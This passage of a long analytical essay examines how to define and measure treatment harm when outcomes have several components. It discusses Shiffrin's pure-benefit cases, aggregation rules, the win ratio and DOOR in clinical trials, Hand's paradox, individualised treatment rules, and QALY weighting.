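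Shiffrin thinks that placing harms and benefits at opposite ends of one scale misses a difference in kind between them. Suppose A rises from −4 to −3 on such a scale while B falls from 2 to 1. A comparative account says that A has benefited and B has been harmed, although B is still much better off than A. She asks why harm in this sense should have any special moral priority. Perry finds the result less strange. If one person's severe schizophrenia becomes milder while another's mild schizophrenia gets worse, it seems right that the first has benefited and the second has been harmed, even if they end up equally ill.

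Shiffrin's best-known case concerns what she calls pure benefits, goods that don't remove or prevent a harm. A rich man wants to give money to the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortable and whom he has no way to contact. He flies over and drops cubes of gold worth $5 million each, taking care not to hit anyone. One cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man may agree that he is better off overall, but he is unsure whether he would have accepted the risk if asked. She argues that the donor has wronged him and that the gold does not justify the injury.

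She contrasts this with harm that prevents a greater harm. A doctor may break an unconscious patient's arm to save her from drowning or brain damage, if nothing suggests that she would refuse. But it seems wrong to inflict a similar injury on an unconscious patient to give her an exceptional memory, even if the memory would benefit her more than the injury would harm her.

Anyone who applies Shiffrin's distinction to type 2 patients needs to know what the scores mean as well as how much they change. These patients' efficacy score rises from 5 to 8. If every point up to 8 represents relief from disease, the drug removes three points of harm and imposes two, so it resembles the rescue. But if a score of 6 means full health and anything higher is an enhancement, only one of the three points removes a harm, and the other two are pure benefit. One point of relief would not justify a loss of two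 points of well-being without the patient's consent. Shiffrin offers no such scale, and this calculation assumes that the points are comparable.

For most serious illnesses, the gain from treatment is mainly relief from disease. Her distinction matters more for cosmetic procedures, drugs that sharpen concentration in healthy people, and many commercial products.

### Replies and the role of consent

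A defender of offsetting can explain the gold case by changing the baseline. The man is better off than if the plane had never flown, but worse off than if the cube had landed at his feet, which would have given him the same gold without the broken arm. By the second comparison, the donor harmed him overall, so we can object to the injury without treating harms and benefits as different in kind.

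The memory operation is harder to explain in this way, because the benefit requires the injury. The defender can say that the operation does no overall harm but violates the patient's right to decide what happens to her. Feinberg held a view of this sort. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg gave every person a right of autonomy over their own life, and thought that benefiting someone in a way they would not voluntarily seek is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition. The same right would presumably rule out the memory operation.

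But autonomy alone does not distinguish the operation from the rescue, since the person consents in neither case. The defender could add that nearly everyone would agree to a broken arm to avoid drowning, while many people would refuse one for a better memory. Shiffrin can respond that this is because averting serious harm matters more than gaining a luxury. They would then disagree about whether that difference belongs in the definition of harm or in a separate account of what we may do to people without asking.

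Perry suspects that other distinctions explain much of Shiffrin's evidence. He thinks illness and injury concern us because they are serious evils, whether or not anyone caused them. We also judge acts more severely than omissions. Someone who accepts both points could agree with Shiffrin about the rescuer and the donor without accepting her general account.

Consent makes a treatment easier to justify but doesn't remove its side effects. Perry argues that, except in special cases, a person who agrees to a harm still suffers it. Feinberg distinguished a setback to a person's interests from a wrong done to them, and consent ordinarily removes only the wrong. If a type 2 patient agrees to the drug and then spends months exhausted, the hospital should still record the loss of well-being, but it has much less reason to think it mistreated the patient.

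A patient who agrees to the drug also doesn't know whether they are type 2. They accept a one in four chance of that result along with chances of the other three. The hospital can describe these prospects and let patients weigh them, so someone who values their energy highly can refuse. Shiffrin's objection has more force when an automated system applies a policy without asking anyone, because the people affected have no chance to refuse.

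### When someone else pays

The argument for offsetting depends on the same person having both the gain and the loss, which may not be true when the loss is in savings. If a type 2 patient pays for the drug, their changes are +3, −1 and −2. If an insurer pays, the patient's changes are +3, 0 and −2, and other people bear the cost through premiums or taxes.

Suppose the drug costs an extra $10,000 per patient and an insurance plan has 100,000 members. Paying for one patient costs each member 10 cents, which hardly counts as a harm. If 2,000 members need the drug, each member pays $200, including the 98,000 who don't receive it. A public health service with a fixed budget might instead fund the drug by cancelling someone else's treatment.

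We may still think that the plan should cover the drug, but Feinberg's argument doesn't support that conclusion, because it combines only the interests of one person. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians treat society as if it were a single person, who can accept a loss now for a larger gain later. When one person loses and another gains, the loser doesn't receive the gain, so we need a reason why the loser should accept the arrangement.

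Such reasons often exist. The members may have joined the plan voluntarily, before they knew who would fall ill, and each gains protection against a large bill. Feinberg also describes pooled interests, where people share a common lot, as family members may. When a couple pays one partner's medical bill from their joint account, the payment sets back the patient's interests too, and the healthy partner may care about the recovery for its own sake. Members of a large insurance plan share the bill, but they usually have no similar stake in a stranger's recovery.

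In *Compensating beneficiaries*, Eggert (2024) argues that people who are permissibly harmed to prevent significantly greater harm may still have a claim to compensation, though not necessarily from whoever harmed them. A health service that cancels one patient's operation to fund another's drug might therefore owe the first patient compensation, even if it made the right decision.

The patient's outcome vector should therefore include a cost only if the patient pays it. Costs that fall on other people should go in their vectors, or in a separate limit on the budget. Otherwise, the patient's recovery could seem to compensate a stranger for a higher premium.

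### Is well-being a part or the whole?

If harm means lower well-being, as the comparative account holds, then listing well-being beside efficacy and savings is odd, because health and money are among the things that make a life go well. A measure of how someone's life is going overall should already include them, so adding them separately counts them twice.

Suppose that overall well-being is the sum of efficacy, savings and mood, and that the −2 in the table is the change in this total for a type 2 patient. Their mood must then have fallen by four points, because 3 − 1 − 4 = −2. The patient is two points worse off overall, and the gain in efficacy cannot offset this loss because the −2 already includes it. Adding up the three entries in the table gives 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, which wrongly suggests that the drug does no overall harm, because this sum counts both the gain in efficacy and the cost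 twice.

The figure could instead come from a narrow psychological measure, such as a mood questionnaire. The −2 would then describe only one part of how the patient is doing, and other changes may or may not offset it. How much a fall in mood matters also depends on what well-being is. If well-being is pleasure and the absence of pain, a good enough measure of feelings over a whole life would capture all of it, and efficacy would matter only through its effects on those feelings. Feinberg holds that well-being consists in advancing one's interests, and that people are often disappointed or frustrated without being harmed. On his view, exhaustion that stops a patient from working would be a setback to their interests, but a few gloomy weeks might not be.

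Defenders of the comparative account often say that its neutrality between theories of well-being is an advantage. De Villiers-Botha argues that the account is not really neutral, because our judgments about harm already rest on assumptions about well-being. In a drug trial, these assumptions affect which questions researchers should ask patients.

Real questionnaires often fall between the two extremes. The EQ-5D, a common measure of health-related quality of life, asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. A drug that relieves arthritis would improve both the EQ-5D score and a separate measure of efficacy, so part of the improvement would appear twice. The overlap can be smaller if the questionnaire covers only the first six months and a drug's main benefit is several extra years of life, since most of that benefit will not show up in the patient's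 answers.

A hospital can avoid double counting by using only a measure of overall well-being, which turns the outcome vector back into a single number. If it wants to keep the components separate, it should choose well-being questions, such as ones about mood and sleep, that overlap as little as possible with the other components.

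## Rules for calling a change in several outcomes harmful

A hospital that treats efficacy, savings and well-being as separate outcomes needs a rule for deciding which combinations of gains and losses count as harm. In the first version of the example, the new drug changed these three components by (+4, −1, +1) for type 1, (+3, −1, −2) for type 2, (−2, −1, +1) for type 3 and (+3, −1, +1) for type 4. The table applies six rules to these changes. The priority rule appears twice because its result depends on which component is ranked first.

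| Rule | The drug harms a person if | Types harmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-component harm | at least one component falls | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% |
| Dominance harm | at least one component falls and none rises | none | 0% |
| Net harm, equal weights | the sum of the changes is negative | 3 | 25% |
| Priority order, efficacy first | the most important component that changes gets worse | 3 | 25% |
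| Priority order, well-being first | the same, with the new order | 2 | 25% |
| Majority of components | more components fall than rise | 2, 3 | 50% |
| Tolerance of less than 2 points | at least one component falls by 2 points or more | 2, 3 | 50% |

So the same drug can count as harming everyone, no one, or only some people, depending on the rule. Two rules can also give the same share of people harmed but differ in which people they count, as the two priority orders do.

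### Any loss, or nothing but losses

Any-component harm needs only the direction of each change, so nobody has to decide how many points of efficacy a point of well-being is worth. But the rule treats a loss of 0.01 points like a loss of 10, and it ignores gains. The new drug harms everyone under this rule because it always costs more. If an insurer pays and the hospital leaves savings out of the patient's vector, the drug harms only types 2 and 3, who make up 50% of patients.

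The rule stops being informative as the number of components grows. Suppose a pill has no systematic effect, and each component is equally likely to end up slightly higher or slightly lower than it would have been without the pill, independently of the others. Then 87.5% of patients are worse off in some respect when there are three components, and 99.9% are when there are ten.

Dominance harm needs the same information and has the opposite fault, since a tiny gain in one outcome is enough for a treatment not to count as harmful. A drug that killed a patient would lower efficacy and well-being, but it would not count as dominance harm if it saved the patient some money. With the useless pill and ten outcome components, only 0.1% of patients would count as harmed. But when a patient does count as harmed, that is hard to dispute, because the patient got nothing in return for the loss.

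These two rules also set limits on the net harm rate, which lies between the dominance rate and the any-component rate whatever positive weights we choose. The weighted sum of a patient's changes is negative under all positive weights if they suffer dominance harm, and under at least some if they suffer any-component harm. Type 1 patients, for example, are worse off overall if a point of savings is worth more than five times as much as a point of efficacy or well-being. For the new drug, the range is 0% to 100%, which is no use to the hospital. Without savings, it is 0% to 50%.

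### Adding up gains and losses

Net harm multiplies each change by a weight and adds the results. With d for the changes and w for the weights, the drug harms a person if

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ < 0

This rule requires much more information than the others: the size of every change and a weight for every component. But it is the only one of the six in which a larger loss always counts for more and a large enough gain can always make up for a loss. Like any harm rate, the net harm rate still doesn't reflect the size of a person's overall loss.

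Changing the weights can move the average and the harm rate in directions that seem contradictory. In the next table, the weight on well-being is doubled and the other two weights stay at 1.

| Patient type | Equal weights | Well-being doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +4 | +5 |
| Type 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Type 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Type 4 | +3 | +4 |
| Mean | +1.25 | +1.5 |
| Net harm rate | 25% | 50% |

Doubling the weight on well-being makes the drug look better on average, but the drug then harms twice as many people. The average rises because the drug improves well-being by 0.25 points on average, and that improvement now counts twice. The harm rate rises because type 2 patients are now harmed. With equal weights, their total is exactly zero because their gain in efficacy offsets their other two losses. Doubling the weight subtracts two more points, which makes their total negative. Type 3 patients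 gain a point from the change, but they started at −2, so their total is still negative.

As the weight on well-being increases, the harm rate rises and then falls. Type 2 patients are worse off overall whenever the weight is above 1, and type 3 patients whenever it is below 3. The rate is therefore 50% between those two values, where both types are harmed, and 25% on either side, where only type 3 patients are harmed at lower weights and only type 2 patients at higher ones. A hospital that maximised the average sum but refused any treatment with a net harm rate above 40% would accept the drug if it weighted the outcomes equally but reject it if it gave well-being twice the weight, even though the drug improves well-being on average.

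### Ranking the components

A priority order ranks the components instead of weighting them. The hospital looks at the most important component first and moves to the next only if the first has not changed. If efficacy comes first, the drug harms only type 3 patients. If well-being comes first, it harms only type 2 patients. If savings come first, it harms every patient, because savings fall for all of them.

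The hospital needs to know how the components are ranked and the direction of each change, but not how much of one component is worth a given amount of another. The drawback is that a loss of 0.01 points in the top component outweighs any gain in the lower ones. This becomes a serious problem when the top component is a fine-grained measurement such as blood pressure. Two values are then almost never exactly equal, so the lower components almost never affect the result.

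Treating small differences as ties, the obvious repair, can create cycles. Suppose efficacy comes before well-being, and efficacy scores within 2 points of each other count as equal. Option A scores 4 for efficacy and 7 for well-being, option B scores 6 and 6, and option C scores 8 and 5. A and B tie on efficacy, so A is better because its well-being is higher. B is better than C for the same reason. But C scores 4 points higher than A on efficacy, which is too large a difference for a tie, so C is better than A. Treating small differences as ties on only the last outcome in the order does not create cycles, because no later outcome breaks those ties.

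### Counting components

The majority rule compares only the number of components that get better with the number that get worse. It needs no weights, order or sizes, so small and large losses count equally. For example, a change of (−10, +0.1, +0.1) would not count as harm.

It can also go round in circles with a single patient whose outcomes are all known in advance. Suppose three treatments would give her these outcome vectors:

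| Treatment | Efficacy | Savings | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A is better than B on efficacy and savings, B is better than C on efficacy and well-being, and C is better than A on savings and well-being. If she starts on A, the rule allows a switch to C, then to B, then back to A. Each switch gains one point on two components and loses two on the third, so the rule counts two improvements and one loss. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with components in place of voters. Unlike the tuberculosis cycle, this one doesn't require patients' outcomes to vary by chance. With equal weights, each treatment totals 6, so no switch causes net harm.

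As in the tuberculosis example, a fixed baseline stops the cycle. If A is standard care, B harms the patient and C does not. But the hospital still can't use the rule to choose between B and C, because B beats C in a direct comparison.

Whether the drug counts as harmful also depends on how the hospital lists the outcomes. Suppose it splits efficacy into tumour size and symptoms, and both move in the same direction for each patient. Type 2 patients now have two improvements and two losses, so the drug no longer counts as harming them, and the share of patients harmed falls from 50% to 25%. If the hospital instead splits well-being into mood and sleep, the drug no longer counts as harming type 3 patients but still counts as harming type 2. Adding up the changes with equal weights has a similar weakness, because splitting a component can count it twice.

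### Ignoring small losses

A tolerance rule sets a threshold for each component and counts only losses that reach it. If every threshold is 2 points, the rule ignores the extra cost of the drug but still counts the loss of well-being for type 2 and the loss of efficacy for type 3. The hospital needs to know how large a loss in each component patients would notice or mind, but it doesn't need to compare components with each other.

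The number of people the drug harms then depends on the threshold. The drug harms everyone if the threshold is 1 point or less, half if it is above 1 and up to 2 points, and nobody if it is above 2 points. With a threshold of 2 points, a loss of 2 counts the same as a loss of 20, and a loss of 1.9 doesn't count. Gains don't count, so a drug that cured a fatal disease but lowered well-being by 2 points would be harmful.

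Small losses can also add up unnoticed. If a hospital adopts a slightly cheaper version of a treatment every year, and each version lowers well-being by 1 point compared with the one before, no single change reaches the threshold, but after five years patients have lost 5 points. As with the majority rule, the hospital can catch this by comparing each version with the original treatment. A tolerance rule probably works best alongside net harm, as a separate protection against losses so severe that the hospital does not want any gain to offset them.

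### Ranked outcomes in clinical trials

Clinical trials already use priority orders, although not to identify which individuals a treatment harms. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (Even and Josse, 2025) describes the usual procedure with an example from cardiology. The statistician compares one treated patient with one control patient. If one died first while the trial was following both, the other wins. If neither died, the winner is the one who had a stroke later or not at all. If neither had a stroke, the winner is the one with fewer hospital admissions for heart failure. If they had the same number of admissions, the pair is a tie.

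Most trials repeat this for every possible pair, so 100 treated patients and 100 controls give 10,000 comparisons. The general method is called generalised pairwise comparisons, and two common summaries of its results are

Win ratio = wins / losses

Net benefit = (wins − losses) / pairs

A win ratio above 1 or a net benefit above 0 favours the treatment. Even and Josse note that the US Food and Drug Administration includes these methods in its guidance on trials with several outcomes.

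The win ratio and the net benefit can give very different impressions of the same trial. If 200 of the 10,000 pairs are wins, 100 are losses and 9,700 are ties, the win ratio is 2 but the net benefit is only 1%. Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints*, warn that the win ratio can mislead when there are many ties. They add that the result depends on how long the trial lasts, because more severe events tend to decide more pairs in longer trials.

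Priority orders have the same weakness in trials. Thomsen and colleagues imagine a trial in which every control patient dies slightly earlier than the treated patients, while every treated patient, and no control patient, has a severe non-fatal event. The treatment wins because of the small delay in death, and the severe events are never compared. *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* gives a more ordinary example. Coronary trials usually rank a heart attack above a repeat procedure to reopen an artery, so a patient with one heart attack loses to a patient who needed several such procedures.

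Desirability of outcome ranking, or DOOR, reduces this problem by ranking patients by their overall outcome. Researchers first assign each patient to one category based on everything that happened to them. From best to worst, the categories might be survival without complications, survival with one complication, survival with two, and death. Researchers then compare patients from the two groups. *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research* argues that the standard practice of analysing one outcome at a time misses how outcomes occur together and accumulate in individual patients. Separate summaries of efficacy, savings and well-being would have the same fault.

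Someone still has to order DOOR's categories, and people disagree about the order. In a survey on pneumonia, *A desirability of outcome ranking for adults with non-severe community-acquired pneumonia*, patients tended to rate uncomfortable but harmless symptoms as less desirable, while physicians concentrated on traditional medical outcomes. *The DOOR is open* (Hamasaki, He and Evans, 2023) describes two ways to analyse the ranking. One estimates the probability that a patient in one group has a more desirable outcome than a patient in the other. The other, called partial credit, gives each category a score from 0 to 100 and lets researchers test how much the conclusion depends on the scores. Partial credit accounts for the distance between categories, but it brings back the numerical scale that ranking was supposed to avoid.

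### Hand's paradox

A trial can have lost pairs even if the treatment harmed nobody. Suppose a drug raises every patient's score by exactly one point, which harms nobody under any of the six rules. If scores without the drug follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, a randomly chosen treated patient will still do worse than a randomly chosen control patient 24% of the time, because some people were healthier to begin with. If the standard deviation is 5 points, this happens 44% of the time and the win ratio falls from about 3.2 to 1.25, even though each patient still gains one point.

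Comparing different people can even reverse the conclusion. Thomsen and colleagues illustrate this with three patients and a single outcome, where higher is better:

| Patient | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |

The treatment helps patients 2 and 3 and harms patient 1. If we compare each patient's treated score with their own untreated score, there are two wins and one loss, a ratio of 2. But if we compare every treated score with every untreated score, there are three wins and six losses, a ratio of 0.5. Patient 1 falls from the top of the group to the bottom, which affects comparisons with everyone else.

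Swapping the two columns gives a case that matters more for avoiding harm. The treatment then has a win ratio of 2 in the trial, but two of the three patients would have been better off without it.

Statisticians call this reversal Hand's paradox after David Hand, whose 1992 paper noted it, according to *Detecting and Understanding the Difference between Natural Mediation Effects* (2024). The paradox affects all the trial methods above. *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) reports that DOOR, the win ratio and the net benefit all rest on the same comparison between different patients. According to that paper, this comparison agrees with the one within patients only under strong assumptions, such as that the treatment changes everyone's outcome by the same amount. If that holds, a treatment harms either everyone or no one, so the assumption is little use to a hospital that worries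 about harming a minority of patients.

The trial result can be right despite the reversal. In the table, the average score falls from 4 without treatment to 3 with it, because patient 1 loses five points while the other two gain only one each. Someone who cares about the size of losses might well agree with the win ratio of 0.5, but that ratio is not a count of the people helped and harmed.

### Cycles between treatments

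Comparisons between patients can also produce cycles, even when there is only one outcome. Demler and Demler (2023), in *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio*, give an example with three treatments. If we read their numbers as years of survival, the first treatment gives 1 year to 40% of patients and 4 years to the other 60%. The second gives 2 years to 70% and 5 years to 30%. The third gives everyone 3 years. A patient on the second outlives a patient on the first with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. The third beats the second with probability 0.7, but the first beats the third with probability 0.6. Average survival is 2.8, 2.9 and 3 years respectively, so ranking the treatments by average produces no cycle, and the third is best.

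Demler and Demler also found a cycle in real data. They compared time to death between the four groups of a trial with 25,371 participants. Group A did better than B, B better than C, C better than D, and D better than A. The win ratios were all very close to 1, so the four treatments may have been about equally good. But they stress that larger samples will not necessarily remove a cycle, because it can be a real property of how outcomes vary.

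They also collect results that limit the danger. Bell curves and other symmetric distributions never form cycles with each other. Three treatments cannot form a cycle in which every win ratio is above about 1.62, and no cycle of any length can have every win ratio above 3. A hospital should therefore be most careful when it chooses among several treatments based on small advantages.

*Success-Odds* (2020) suggests a remedy, using three dice that beat each other in a circle with win ratios of about 1.3. The remedy is to compare each die with a mixture of all three, rather than with another die. Each die then has a win ratio of exactly 1, and the cycle disappears.

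### Comparing patients who resemble each other

Even and Josse try to bring the trial methods closer to the comparison that matters to a patient. Ideally, a trial would measure the probability that a patient does better with treatment than the same patient would without it, but nobody can observe this. The traditional win ratio uses the probability that a random treated patient does better than a random control patient. Even and Josse propose using the probability that a treated patient does better than a control patient with the same recorded characteristics, such as age, sex and severity of illness.

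The example has four men and two women. The treatment raises each man from a low score to a somewhat higher one and drops each woman from the highest score to the lowest, so it helps two thirds of the patients. Half of each sex receive it. If we compare all treated patients with all controls, the treatment wins only 4 of the 9 pairs, those between a treated man and an untreated man, so the statistician would recommend against it. If we compare men with men and women with women, it wins two thirds of the time.

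More generally, if a share α of the population loses in this way, the treatment wins (1 − α)² of the comparisons between random patients and 1 − α of those between patients of the same sex. The two conclusions differ when α is between about 29% and 50%. Even and Josse note that their measure also favours whatever helps the larger share of people, while the average effect depends on the size of gains and losses.

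The improvement depends on recording the right characteristics. In this example, matching would not help if nobody had recorded the patients' sex. The new probability equals the ideal one if, among patients with the same characteristics, the outcome with treatment is independent of the outcome without it. Even and Josse call this assumption strong and don't expect it to hold in general, so their measure is better seen as an approximation.

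They applied it to CRASH-3, a trial of tranexamic acid for traumatic brain injury, using a random sample of 6,000 of its 12,737 patients. They ranked death within 28 days first, followed by vascular events such as strokes and heart attacks, then days in hospital. Neither the average effect on each outcome nor the traditional win ratio was statistically significant. When they matched each patient with the most similar patient in the other group, the result became significant and favoured the placebo.

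That finding needs some caution because at least one of their methods counted ties as losses for the treatment. Similar patients are more likely to have identical outcomes, so matching them could make the treatment look worse without changing how many patients it helps or harms. Even and Josse say their result does not contradict the original trial, which supported the drug only for some patients.

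### A treatment rule built on paired comparisons

Comparing similar patients also makes it possible to choose a treatment for each kind of patient. In March 2025, Petit, Biau and Porcher (2025), in *Optimal treatment regimes for the net benefit of a treatment*, turned the net benefit into a policy. They score a pair +1 if the treated patient did better on the ranked outcomes, −1 if the control patient did better, and 0 for a tie. For patients with characteristics x, they define the individualised pairwise benefit as

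IPB(x) = P(treated patient does better) − P(control patient does better)

where both patients have characteristics x. The policy gives the treatment to everyone whose IPB is positive. Petit and colleagues prove that, averaged over all patients, no other policy based on the same characteristics beats it in such comparisons.

The difficulty is that a trial rarely contains two patients with exactly the same characteristics. Their main method gets round this in four steps:

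1. Pair every treated patient with every control patient and record the score of each pair.
2. Train a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories, to predict whether a pair will be a win, a loss or a tie from the characteristics of both patients.
3. For a new patient, enter the same characteristics on both sides of the pair.
4. Subtract the predicted probability of a loss from that of a win, and treat the patient if the answer is positive.

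The number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the trial, and a trial with 1,000 patients in each group gives a million pairs. Petit and colleagues therefore also propose training many classifiers on smaller random sets of pairs and averaging their predictions.

They tested the basic method on simulated trials where they knew the best policy. With 400 patients, the learned policy chose the right treatment for about 81% to 83% of people, depending on the simulation. With 2,000 patients, this rose to between 85% and 87%. In most of its mistakes, the learned policy withheld a treatment that the best policy would have given.

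As a real example, Petit and colleagues used the Third International Stroke Trial, in which 3,035 people with a stroke caused by a blocked artery received either a clot-dissolving drug or the same care without it. The drug carries early risks. The share of patients alive and independent after six months was 1.4 percentage points higher with the drug, but the confidence interval included zero. Petit and colleagues ranked disability at six months first and quality of life second, and treated differences of up to 5 points in quality of life as ties. Because quality of life comes last in the order, this margin can't create the kind of cycle described earlier. They trained the classifier on 70% of the patients, using 61 characteristics recorded before treatment, and evaluated the policy on the rest.

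| Comparison | Average pairwise benefit |
|---|---|
| Treat everyone, compared with treating no one | 0.049 |
| Learned policy, compared with treating everyone | 0.037 |
| Learned policy, compared with treating no one | 0.086 |

The last row means that when we compare patients under the policy with untreated patients who share their characteristics, wins exceed losses by 8.6 percentage points. This does not mean that the policy helps 8.6% of patients. The policy recommended the drug for 1,711 of the 3,035 patients, somewhat more often for those with mild to moderate strokes, but no simple description captured who should receive it. The standard errors were at most 0.005, but they leave out the uncertainty in training the classifier. Petit and colleagues did not work out confidence intervals for the method, and they filled in missing data only once, which they say would not be enough in a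 real application.

The policy sets no limit on harm to individual patients. It gives the drug to a group of similar patients if wins outnumber losses by any margin, and it counts a difference of one disability grade as much as a difference of several. Hand's paradox can also still occur within a group. If the three patients in the earlier table had identical records, the policy would deny all three a treatment that helps two of them, and if the table's columns were exchanged, it would give all three a treatment that harms two of them.

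## Where the weights come from and whether they exist

Calculating net harm requires a weight for every component. Weights act as exchange rates between components, so if well-being has twice the weight of efficacy, one point of well-being is worth two points of efficacy. We can't interpret these weights without knowing the units in which each component is measured.

### Weights and units

If a point of savings in the new-drug example is $1,000 and someone re-enters the same data in hundreds of dollars, every −1 in the savings column becomes −10. With equal weights, the net changes for the four types go from +4, 0, −2 and +3 to −5, −9, −11 and −6. The net harm rate rises from 25% to 100%, although the patients' actual outcomes are the same. To restore the old results, the weight on savings has to fall from 1 to 0.1.

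Equal weights set an exchange rate between outcomes, so they are not a neutral default. Statisticians often divide each component by its standard deviation to make the components comparable, but this also sets an exchange rate, which then depends on how much the patients in one dataset differ on each component.

Moving the zero point of the well-being scale doesn't change the amount of harm, because harm depends on changes in well-being. If the scale ran from 100 to 110 instead of 0 to 10, a type 2 patient would still lose two points, falling from 107 to 105. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) describes three common kinds of scale. On a ratio scale, such as mass, only the unit is arbitrary. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the zero point is arbitrary too. An ordinal scale gives only the order.

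Many questionnaires may give only ordinal scores, which is a problem for any weighted sum. If the well-being scores 5, 6 and 7 are only labels for "worse", "middling" and "better", then 5, 6 and 20 would preserve the order equally well, but the type 2 patient's loss would grow from 2 points to 15. Adjusting the weight can't fix this, because the new labels stretch some differences and leave others unchanged. One could reduce every component to a ranking, or turn rankings into numbers by counting how many alternatives each option beats. Hedden and Nebel object that reducing everything to rankings may discard useful information, and that inventing numbers is arbitrary.

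### Length and quality of life

Health economists have a standard way to trade off living longer against living better. They give each state of health a quality weight, where full health is 1, being dead is 0, and a state that people consider worse than death is negative. Multiplying the weight by the number of years spent in that state gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs.

This can settle cases like the prostate cancer example, where surgery might lengthen a man's life but make it less comfortable. Suppose observation would give him 10 years at a quality of 0.9, or 9 QALYs, and surgery would give him 12 years at 0.7, or 8.4 QALYs, so surgery harms him overall. If his quality of life after surgery were 0.8, he would have 9.6 QALYs and surgery would benefit him. The result changes at 0.75, so a modest disagreement about the quality weight can reverse it.

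These weights traditionally come from two kinds of interview. In a time trade-off, the interviewer asks someone to imagine living for 10 years with a condition, then asks how many years in full health would be equally good. If the answer is 7, the weight is 0.7. In a standard gamble, the person chooses between living with the condition and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills them at once. If they would accept up to a 15% risk of death, the weight is 0.85.

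The two methods often disagree, even for the same person. People who dislike gambling with their lives accept only small risks, which pushes the standard gamble's weights up. People who care less about the distant future readily give up years at the end of life, which pushes the time trade-off's weights down. Calculating QALYs also assumes that a year in a given state is worth the same however long the state lasts. Someone who would give up 3 years out of 10 should then give up 6 out of 20. But a person may cope with severe pain for a month and find 20 years of it unbearable, or refuse to give up any time before a child has grown up.

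### Health and money

Net monetary benefit adds cost to the comparison:

Net monetary benefit = threshold × QALYs gained − extra cost

The threshold is the amount a payer will spend for one more QALY. NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, long used a range of £20,000 to £30,000. A drug that adds 0.4 QALYs per patient and costs £10,000 more than standard care has a net monetary benefit of £8,000 − £10,000 = −£2,000 at the lower threshold and £12,000 − £10,000 = +£2,000 at the upper one.

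Although the figure is negative, the drug does not harm the patient, who gains 0.4 QALYs and pays nothing. The threshold can be interpreted as the price at which the health service could produce health elsewhere. If £20,000 buys a QALY elsewhere, spending £10,000 on this patient deprives other patients of 0.5 QALYs, which is more than this patient gains.

If the patient pays for the drug, the relevant threshold is how much money a QALY is worth to them, which depends partly on how much they have. The same drug at the same price could then harm a poor patient overall and benefit a rich one. That seems to describe correctly how each patient fares, but it would be a bad reason for a public service to favour the rich.

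### Do QALYs disadvantage disabled people?

In a hypothetical case, two people will die without a treatment that would give each of them 10 more years. One would return to full health. The other uses a wheelchair, a state valued at 0.7 in the survey behind the QALY weights. Treating the first person produces 10 QALYs and treating the second produces 7, so a health service that could treat only one and wanted to maximise QALYs would let the disabled person die. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy in 1987, because the person has the disability and then gets lower priority for treatment as a result.

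The problem can carry over to measures of harm. If a medical error killed both people after treatment, the harm rate would count each of them once, but the harm value would include a loss of 10 QALYs for one and 7 for the other.

Defenders of QALYs reply that the lower weight also makes disability worth treating or preventing. If life with a condition had a weight of 1, a drug that relieved the condition would add no QALYs, and a health service would have no reason to buy it. This reply is strong when a treatment improves quality of life, but it does much less to justify placing a lower value on saving a disabled person's life.

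Another response is to survey people who live with a disability instead of the general public, whose answers usually determine the weights. People with a disability often rate their own lives higher than outsiders expect, so this would narrow the gap, but it would also lower the measured benefit of relieving the condition.

A third approach counts each added year of life equally for everyone and uses quality weights only for improvements in health, so disabled people's added years count in full. The drawback is that two drugs that each add five years get the same score for those years, even if one leaves patients in constant pain.

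The objection mainly concerns choices between people, so it has less force, but still some, when a doctor compares two treatments for the same patient. If the patient's quality weight is 0.7, losing a year of life means losing 0.7 QALYs, and an improvement of 0.1 over the remaining eight years would make up for it, but if the weight is 0.85, the same improvement would not be enough.

### Asking patients

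QALY weights are usually averages, and a type 2 patient may care about exhaustion much more than the average person does. Asking patients for their own weights may not solve this, because few people know whether they value efficacy 1.4 times as much as well-being. Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021) note that patients without special training can't be expected to choose the parameters of a composite outcome.

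Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, instead use a questionnaire written in terms patients can understand. The answers give information about the weights. This approach assumes that patients have fairly stable preferences and can predict how they would feel about outcomes they may never have experienced. The wording of the questions can also affect the answers.

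Butler and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of utility functions, the best treatment rule is also the best rule for some weighted sum of the outcomes. With two outcomes, it is therefore enough to estimate one number. But the result is about which rule is best on average, and it doesn't imply that the weighted sum correctly identifies which individuals are harmed.

Researchers can also prepare several sets of weights in advance. *Estimating optimal individualized treatment rules with multistate processes* suggests getting them from clinicians or a survey of patients, estimating a treatment rule for each set, and giving a new patient the rule whose weights are closest to their own. Zitovsky, Wilson and Kosorok (2023), in *A Flexible Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Into Q-Learning*, add patient preferences to Q-learning, a method for choosing a series of treatments over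 time.

### Inferring weights from doctors' choices

When nobody has asked the patients, their medical records may still contain some evidence. Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, assume that doctors try to do what is best for each patient and partly succeed. With two outcomes, Y and Z, they write the patient's utility as

U = ωY + (1 − ω)Z

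where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. They estimate it roughly as follows:

1. Predict both outcomes under each treatment from the patient's characteristics.
2. For each possible ω, work out which treatment would be best for each patient.
3. Assume that doctors choose the best treatment with some probability, which may vary between patients.
4. Select the ω and the probability that make the doctors' actual choices most likely.

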